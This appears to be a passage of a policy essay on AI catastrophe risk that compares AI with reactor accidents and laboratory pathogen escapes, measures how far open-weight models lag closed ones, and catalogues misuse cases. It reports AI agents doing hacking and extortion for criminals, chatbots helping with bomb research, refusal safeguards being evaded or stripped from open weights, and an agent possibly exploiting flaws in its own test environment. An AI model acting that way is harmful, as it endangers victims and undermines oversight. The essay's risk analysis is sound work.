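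Much of the disagreement is about tiny doses. Radiation experts commonly assume that one sievert adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionally less. If 100 million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, less than most people get from natural sources in a year, this assumption implies 5,000 extra deaths. Around 20 million of them will die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra 5,000. Researchers who count more people with tiny doses, or who assume a higher risk per unit of dose, get much larger totals.

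On any of these estimates, one of the nearly 400 reactors then operating caused the entire disaster. Closing half of the others would have halved the expected number of accidents but wouldn't have made Chernobyl any smaller. The frequency of reactor accidents is therefore adoption-proportional, but the size of each accident is not, and an average can hide this. If every severe accident killed 10,000 people, the average at the target rate would be 440 deaths a year, but most years would have none.

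The same could be true of AI agents, except that their number can grow much faster. A reactor takes years to build, but a company can start another thousand agents in minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single developer runs a million agent sessions a day and one session in a billion ends in a serious accident. The developer would have an accident about every 1,000 days. If it ran a hundred times as many sessions, it would have one about every ten days, even if no other organisation had adopted the agents.

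Reactors also have a physical limit that AI may lack. An accident can release only the radioactive material at the site, so engineers can work out a worst case in advance. The worst case for an AI agent depends on which other computers it can reach and what those computers control, and its developer may not know either of these things.

### Accidents that nobody can design out

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why such accidents keep happening. He began the book after studying Three Mile Island, where a valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. Each of these faults was minor, and the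 operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

Perrow argued that accidents of this kind are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't stop a failure from spreading. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so if one department gets its timetable wrong, the others can carry on teaching. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are a natural product of such systems, even if they are rare.

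According to this theory, safety devices can contribute to accidents because each one adds parts that can interact. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons and strictly limit genetic engineering, but could tolerate and improve systems such as air travel.

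Other researchers had studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems almost without accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. This case should have favoured the more optimistic theory, since the military had discipline, plenty of money and every reason to avoid an accident.

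Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a linked airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them. In 1979, a training exercise appeared on live warning screens as a massive Soviet missile attack, and officers needed several minutes to establish that no missiles were coming.

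Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war could reflect good safeguards or luck, and Sagan's cases suggest some of both. He also found that military organisations sometimes hid their failures or treated a near miss as proof that the safety system worked, and this matters more for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis relies on early warnings, but Sagan's research suggests that an organisation can receive them for years and learn less from them than outsiders would hope.

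The normal-technology view includes a good answer to Perrow, which is that people can loosen the coupling. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading and give people time to understand what is happening. The automatic shut-offs and limited access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI would work similarly. But a company has to give up some speed to loosen the coupling, and competition makes that harder.

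### Viruses that left the laboratory

Laboratories are the closest precedent for a catastrophe that requires no adoption. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Most were laboratory accidents, but some were deliberate attacks. The list has some obvious errors, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium, but it includes events that earlier lists missed.

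In 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air because of a miscommunication about a filter that workers had removed for cleaning. Manheim and Lewis put the death toll at more than 100, while a 1990s investigation led by the biologist Matthew Meselson identified 66 deaths. People almost never catch anthrax from one another, so most victims were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

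Influenza has no such limit. In 1977 a strain appeared that closely resembled one from around 1950, which is very unusual because influenza normally changes every year. It infected millions of people worldwide. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action introduced the virus, but nobody has established how. It may have escaped from research, possibly weapons research, or come from a live vaccine trial, and they don't rule out deliberate release.

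The number of cases caused by one escape depends heavily on how contagious the pathogen is. If each infected person infects R others on average, one escape leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … cases. When R is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − R), so an R of 0.5 gives two cases and an R of 0.9 gives ten. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit. The outbreak may die out early by luck, but otherwise it grows until people intervene or it runs out of people to infect.

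SARS, the respiratory disease that killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003, escaped from laboratories three times within a year of the end of that epidemic. According to Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, procedural errors caused all three:

- **Singapore, August 2003**: 84 people exposed and one infected.
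- **Taiwan, December 2003**: 74 exposed and one infected.
- **Beijing, April 2004**: 747 exposed and 11 infected. Manheim and Lewis report that two researchers caught the virus and that the mother of one of them died.

The Singapore case began when the SARS virus contaminated a sample of West Nile virus. In *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of the field, Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) list poor training, poor record-keeping and problems with air filters in that case. The outbreaks were loosely coupled, in Perrow's terms, because SARS normally takes several days to pass from one person to the next, which gave health officials time to trace and isolate contacts and push R below 1.

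Software can spread much faster, as the Morris worm did. A large AI model could spread to fewer computers, because most can't run one, and a computer's owner can switch it off. But unlike a virus, which can't look for a missing filter, an AI agent that is good at finding security flaws may find the ones in its own test environment.

### What the surveys of escapes can't count

Blacksell and colleagues found 309 laboratory infections between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped containment. About half of the infections involved a single type of salmonella, largely because of one outbreak among students and staff at American teaching and clinical laboratories. One of the 16 escapes, from a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019, led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people mostly catch from animals. The factory had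 used expired disinfectant. This escape infected about 34 times as many people as all 309 laboratory infections combined, even though brucellosis hardly spreads between people.

The surveys also miss many incidents. A search of the medical literature had found only three of Manheim and Lewis's 71 events, and they describe their list as a lower bound. Most of their cases are American, which they attribute partly to the amount of research in the United States and partly to laws that let outsiders request official records. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, covers 2000 to 2024 and reports 712 infections, more than twice as many as Blacksell and colleagues found. The three additional years are unlikely to explain the whole increase, so part of it probably comes from different search methods.

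Canada requires laboratories to report incidents. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 361 confirmed exposures there from 2016 to 2022. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in more than two decades. Most exposures don't lead to infection, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that few laboratory incidents reach a journal or newspaper.

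Few exposures turn into outbreaks. American laboratories sent the government 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, and none of the 11 people died or infected anyone else. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if each infection had a 20% chance of spreading, there would be about a 9% chance that none of the 11 would spread. The infections also involved different pathogens, some of which rarely spread between people.

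### Counting and inspecting the laboratories

The number of maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories, which handle pathogens such as Ebola that are often lethal and usually have no available treatment, has risen quickly. The United States had only two before 1990, according to *Oversight Without Obstruction*, and by 2010–11 there were 38 worldwide. In testimony to Congress, Koblentz (2023) put the total at 69, up from 59 two years earlier, but this includes planned and unfinished laboratories. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* gives 51 for 2023. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of 43 and 110 from other sources. About three quarters of those in operation are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*.

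BSL-4 laboratories may not be the main concern. Of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found, 12 involved pathogens from the second-highest risk group, and only one involved the highest. Researchers usually handle the second-highest group at BSL-3. One study found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, though CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* notes that no comprehensive list exists. If the same pattern held for AI, inspectors who concentrated on the few most capable models could miss many accidents with slightly less capable ones.

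Accidents don't reliably make laboratories safer either. Manheim and Lewis describe a University of New Mexico laboratory that had an anthrax incident in 2003 and another incident in 2004. At the University of Chicago, a researcher died of plague in 2009, and someone in the same laboratory caught anthrax in 2011. The second infection was recognised quickly, though, perhaps because of the earlier death. A professor at Texas A&M invented a supposedly foolproof chamber for experiments with airborne germs, and a researcher caught brucellosis while cleaning it.

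Restriction has had some success with pathogens as well. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, became the last person known to die of the disease. The World Health Organization then persuaded countries to destroy or transfer their samples, until only two laboratories officially held any. But in 2014 staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten, decades-old vials of smallpox. Copies of an AI model are much easier to lose track of than glass vials.

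Nobody inspects high-containment laboratories the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Garbuglia and colleagues report that there is no comprehensive international register and no consistent, binding international oversight. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat for over a decade. Biological weapons work would also be harder to detect by inspection than uranium, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory. Large AI training runs are easier to find, since they need big data centres, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect monitoring to become less practical as training gets cheaper. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but at a data centre they would have to work out what the models trained there could do.

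## How fast dangerous capabilities spread compared with business use

Copying an AI model is much easier than building another bomb or virus laboratory, so a dangerous capability can reach the public long before most businesses have worked out how to use it. The share of American firms using AI rose by about four percentage points in the eight months to July 2026. Open-weight models, meanwhile, were about four months behind the best closed models.

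### Business use

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18% said they did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, an increase of half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031.

Large companies are moving faster. The consulting firm McKinsey found in its August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit was still 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since factories also gained little from electric motors until their owners had reorganised the work. But it is only modest evidence for their view, because companies often can't tell how much of their profit comes from one tool.

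Some businesses can change quickly once they have reorganised their work around AI. The European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from American AI coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The engineers already wrote code with AI, so Revolut only had to replace the model. In a Capgemini survey that Cybernews cites, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

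### Access

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, or about one person in seven. That figure overstates how many people have access to dangerous capabilities, because an ordinary account comes with safeguards and doesn't include OpenAI's most powerful hacking tools. A better measure is how long it takes for a model that anyone can download to match what the best closed models could do.

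Researchers estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by checking when a closed model first reached the same score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index combining many tests from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It found an average gap of 8 points since January, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of around three months. The latest estimate, from December 3, 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

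Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a Claude model four months older. On the simulated networks, it only matched one almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. It used a different index, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

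These figures are less certain than they look, partly because progress comes in jumps. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match them. The Decoder reported that in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

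The other problem is that the tests themselves may mismeasure the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis that compares public and private tests, concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the general lag would be nearer eight months than four. The analysis also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because the outside companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them badly.

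By November, a downloadable DeepSeek model was not far behind one that OpenAI offered only to approved customers. When the evaluation company Vals had both attack simulated corporate networks, OpenAI's model achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 objectives there and DeepSeek's met 21.

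The price of a given capability also falls quickly. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average price per task of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 ($15.17) and GLM-5.2 ($6.12) was proportionally much smaller. These figures use advertised prices and cover only tasks that the cheaper model can already do, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly on the long simulated attack.

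The largest free models need expensive hardware, but this barrier doesn't last long either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Why the two speeds differ

A person who wants to misuse a model needs only an account, or a download and a rented computer, while a hospital has to go through the slow steps of adoption. The hospital also needs the model to be far more reliable. It can't let an AI agent that fails nine times in ten prescribe drugs, but a thief may be willing to run the same agent repeatedly until it succeeds.

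Dangerous capabilities can spread almost independently of business use. At the rate found in the Census survey, only about 2% more American firms start using AI in the four months it takes open-weight models to catch up.

### What narrows access

AI companies can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities in several ways. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group before everyone else. It can also vet its users, train the model to refuse some requests, or use classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content in requests and answers and block it.

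Anthropic relied mainly on vetting through Project Glasswing for Mythos Preview. The US government later went further and imposed export controls. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with the controls, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) quotes. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

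The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for selected customers. Security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and other companies were already using it.

Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3, but only briefly. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two hacking tests and spent two weeks evaluating its safety with vetted security partners before it released the weights. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often undo its training to refuse requests. In AISI's tests, safeguards barely hindered the open-weight models.

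American policy has concentrated on closed models, which are the easiest to control. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer." During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already proposed assuming that a capability will spread and working to reduce the harm it does. They argued that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as more developers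 build advanced AI.

Toner accepts that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them, but she objects to restricting access indefinitely because any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world in which bombs required less and less uranium, until governments had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

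A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, and Toner supports limited delays for this reason. It can also start preparing earlier if researchers forecast dangerous capabilities well. When she wrote, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

Four months is plenty of time for a well-staffed software company to fix many security bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 in its Firefox browser in April 2026 after getting Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In four months, Mozilla would fix about 120 bugs at the old rate and nearly 1,700 at April's rate, although the AI would presumably start to run out of bugs to find.

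Firefox may be an unusually favourable case. Mediafax also summarises a study of 13 large American companies with early access to Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms, or about 36 extra per company each month. The increase was only about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic had chosen the 13 companies, so they may have differed from the others anyway, and the study did not measure how many attacks the disclosures prevented.

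Most organisations don't write their own software and have to wait for someone else's fix, then install it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of hospitals needs 12 weeks to approve, buy and test better defences, and can then protect 5% of its computers each week:

| Length of the buffer | Weeks left after preparation | Computers protected in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 5% |
| 4 months | 5 | 27% |
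| 6 months | 14 | 70% |
| 7 months | 18 | 92% |

In four months, the hospitals could protect only about a quarter of the computers. Three more months would be enough to protect most of the rest, because the 12 weeks of preparation would already be done. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would add 10 percentage points to the four-month figure, and a forecast that let the hospitals start a month earlier would add more than 20. A company that could prepare in two weeks and protect a quarter of its computers each week would finish in six weeks, so it would hardly matter to that company whether the lag was three months or seven.

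Publishing a fix before users receive the update can briefly increase the danger, because the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Mozilla publishes some Firefox fixes this way. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The software developer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI can find and repair security flaws in the time left, but that deploying the fixes is still hard.

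During October's run of flaws, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that emergency cybersecurity teams were under strain. Lambert thought this showed the system was working, since more people were being assigned to repairs. That may be true, but a system that depends on exhausted specialists has little capacity for a second emergency.

Four months is less adequate for preparing against biological threats. Governments could stockpile more masks in that time, but Toner's list of measures also includes a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have sought for decades. She doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all.

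### When restrictions block defenders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending them real attack commands. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker," according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log from leaving the company.

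The complaint quickly became part of the argument over open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a July letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nvidia also launched an alliance to share open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. It also reports that the Trump administration had made limits on hacking a condition of releasing the American models, so the companies weren't solely responsible for the refusals.

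Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, but it said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial ones. It advised having a capable model tested and ready before an attack. The case supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that a model often can't identify the purpose of a request. But it is a better argument for vetting defenders in advance than for removing the safety measures, because a company under attack can't wait several days for approval, and most hospitals don't have the hardware or staff to run GLM-5.2 themselves.

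GLM-5.2 was also good enough for the job despite being months behind the frontier. Defenders apparently don't need the best available model to read a log after an attack, though they may need it to find flaws before attackers do. Platformer warns against generalizing too far from this, since an open-weight model as capable as Mythos might well help hackers more than defenders. One reason, according to Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, is that a hospital can't change its tactics as fast as a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week.

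### If the lag were longer or shorter

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the lag at a few months at most and concluded that restrictions can't gain much time. Most of the 2026 measurements are consistent with that lag, although the cyber estimates are at the upper end of what "a few months" could mean. Their conclusion is harder to accept in full, because in the hospital example four months is enough time to protect only a quarter of the computers, while seven is enough to protect nearly all of them.

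If the lag grew to three years, restrictions would look much more attractive, because few people could misuse a new capability during that time and even slow organisations could prepare. If it shrank to three weeks, restrictions would do almost nothing to prevent misuse. But Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred approach would also work less well, because the hospitals in the example would still be approving their budgets when the capability became available to everyone. Governments would have to build defences based on forecasts, before anyone had demonstrated the danger.

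Companies and governments can influence the lag. It depends partly on whether a handful of developers, many of them Chinese, keep publishing their best models. Some American companies accuse Chinese developers of catching up through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to Platformer, the US government said in July that it would look into this and consider sanctions. If distillation is a large part of why these developers catch up so quickly, stopping it could add months to the lag, but companies like Hugging Face would also have weaker models to fall back on.

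## What individuals and small groups have done with frontier AI

If dangerous capabilities reach the public within months, people who want to misuse them have already had many chances. Police and AI companies have described dozens of cases since the start of 2025. Some people asked chatbots about explosives before a bombing, and others had AI agents break into companies and steal data. None of these cases came close to a catastrophe. The deadliest was an explosion in New Delhi that killed more than a dozen people, and it is unclear how much AI contributed.

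| Case | Who acted | AI's alleged part | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | One special-forces soldier | Answers about explosives | Soldier's suicide, seven minor injuries | Police; OpenAI's reply |
| Rakuten Mobile fraud, Japan, 2025 | Three boys aged 14 to 16 | Help with a program that used bought passwords | Over 1,000 fraudulent phone lines | Police; Japanese press |
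| Palm Springs bombing, May 2025 | Two men | Research on explosives | Bomber dead, clinic gutted | Federal complaint, no trial |
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | One criminal | Most of the hacking, ransom notes | Theft of medical and financial records | AI company only |
| New Delhi explosion, November 2025 | A militant group | Research on bomb-making | More than a dozen deaths | Private monitoring group |
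| Internet café chain, Japan, 2025 | A boy of 17 and an alleged accomplice | Help writing the attack program | Theft of 7.25 million customer records | Police; boy's confession |
| European political parties, 2026 | One activist | Much of the hacking, a search site for stolen data | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations | AI company only |
| Rocket programme, Yemen, 2026 | A weapons cell | Guidance software | None known; test apparently failed | AI company only |
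| Biology research, 2026 | Working scientists | Grant applications, data analysis | None known | AI company only |

### Bombers who asked a chatbot

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, an instant before it exploded. Fortune (2025) reported that the blast caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. Five days earlier, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, he had asked ChatGPT how to acquire and use explosive materials. The county sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of ChatGPT a "game changer" (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). According to Police1, he said he knew of no earlier case in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device.

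ChatGPT probably made very little difference. OpenAI said in a statement published by Scripps News that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. He was also an experienced soldier, and his device was still crude. The low number of injuries is a poor measure of AI's contribution, though. McMahill thought Livelsberger had planned more damage and that the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the blast, while Livelsberger wrote that he didn't intend to kill anyone else.

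In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and gutting the building. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that he had met Daniel Park in fringe online forums for people opposed to human procreation. The US Department of Justice accuses Park of shipping and paying for large quantities of an explosive ingredient (*Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*). The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the total was about 270 pounds and that Park spent two weeks at Bartkus's home the winter before the bombing.

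The evidence about AI is weaker. The AI Incident Database entry that includes *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) describes the chatbot use only as alleged, and news reports differ on who did the research. Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic* says Park used the chatbot, whereas the Los Angeles Times, citing the federal complaint, reports that Bartkus did research three days before Park arrived. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no trial resolved the question. Whoever did the research, the men still needed the materials and the experiments in Bartkus's garage, which a chatbot couldn't supply.

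*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors terrorists' use of the internet, found that an al-Qaeda-aligned group had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the New Delhi explosion. This is weak evidence that the group needed ChatGPT, since people also research bombs with search engines. Police in Montreal made a similar allegation in August 2026 against a teenager suspected of planning a school attack. Most details of that case are still secret, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a study from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT).

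After the Las Vegas explosion, McMahill said he didn't believe any agency could have flagged Livelsberger's questions. By late 2026, threatening chats were reaching the police, who made three arrests in about five weeks. The first was in Sydney, where a man had allegedly told Claude he would shoot children at a childcare centre. His lawyer called this an outburst caused by stress after he had tried to use Claude to treat an ear infection, according to The Straits Times' *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*.

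In Budapest, police detained a 22-year-old foreign student over chats with an AI about killing an acquaintance with a knife. She said she had been drunk and couldn't remember the chats, and prosecutors released her, according to 444's *Elfogták a Budapesten élő külföldi nőt, aki mesterséges intelligenciával chatelt* (2026). In Lahore, police arrested a 17-year-old who had allegedly asked Claude about making a bomb to attack his place of study. Rediff's *Pakistan Arrests Teen For Alleged AI-Assisted Bomb Plot On School* (2026) reports that police found no explosives and had not yet established whether the plan went beyond online discussion.

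None of these three people attacked anyone, so their cases aren't evidence about whether AI makes attacks easier. They do complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model usually can't recognise a harmful plan, because some users describe the plan to it. A careful attacker wouldn't describe the plan, and models don't refuse reliably. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reported that in November 2026 US government investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing.

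### Data theft by very small groups

AI has helped hackers, including schoolchildren, much more clearly than it has helped bombers. In early 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys who had met through online games, according to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025). The boys had bought billions of stolen logins and used a homemade program to open more than 1,000 Rakuten Mobile phone lines, which they resold for about $50,000. They had used ChatGPT to make the program more efficient, according to Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT*.

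Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has confirmed that someone used illegally obtained passwords to access Rakuten customers' information. A police spokesman confirmed arrests to the news agency AFP, but the details of ChatGPT's role came from Japanese newspapers, according to The Standard's *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts*. The boys' most important resource was probably the stolen passwords, which they had bought without help from AI.

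A later Japanese case affected many more people. Police say a 17-year-old from Osaka used ChatGPT to write a program that took about 7.25 million membership records from an internet café chain. He admitted it and said finding vulnerabilities was fun, according to Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). A second suspect, arrested in July 2026 at 18, denies part of the allegations, according to Adnkronos' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026).

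Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for ways in, collected passwords, chose which data to take and studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but Anthropic gives no figure for what anyone paid. The criminal had supplied a file of preferred hacking methods, so they probably had some hacking experience.

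The same report describes someone in Britain who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believes the seller couldn't have written the encryption without Claude. It inferred this from the seller's requests, which is reasonable but not conclusive, since competent programmers also ask AI to write code they could write themselves. The report doesn't name any victims.

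The best-known case from 2025 is a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected that September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, rather than to an individual or a small private group. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, and broke into a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

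GTG-1002's methods spread quickly, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that every class of hacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used AI agents in a similar way. One was a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026, about half a year after Anthropic detected the state-sponsored campaign. Free software for running such attacks had made the approach easier to copy.

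The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and took donor and membership records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. With Claude's help, the activist also built a dark web site where anyone could search for people linked to a political movement. The activist used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid AI service, throughout the month-long campaign. This removed the need for a normal account and made the activity appear to come from the keys' owners.

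Small criminal groups did even more damage. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data for ransom, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. AI agents did nearly all the work in another theft, which affected about 200 customers of a software company. The hackers also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes. Anthropic reports this only as a claim, but it is one of the few hints of physical danger in its cybercrime cases.

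Another group included two Chinese undergraduates and targeted roughly 50 organisations. In a month, one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible software flaws that were previously unknown. The students weren't novices. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic considers the operation espionage, and some of the information the group collected matched Chinese intelligence priorities, so it may not have been a private venture.

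Criminals have also tried to get models that the public can't use. A Russian-speaking hacker who had previously robbed hotel-booking platforms attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt failed, which is encouraging for supporters of restricted access, but the attacks show that restricted models attract thieves.

### Weapons, surveillance and biology

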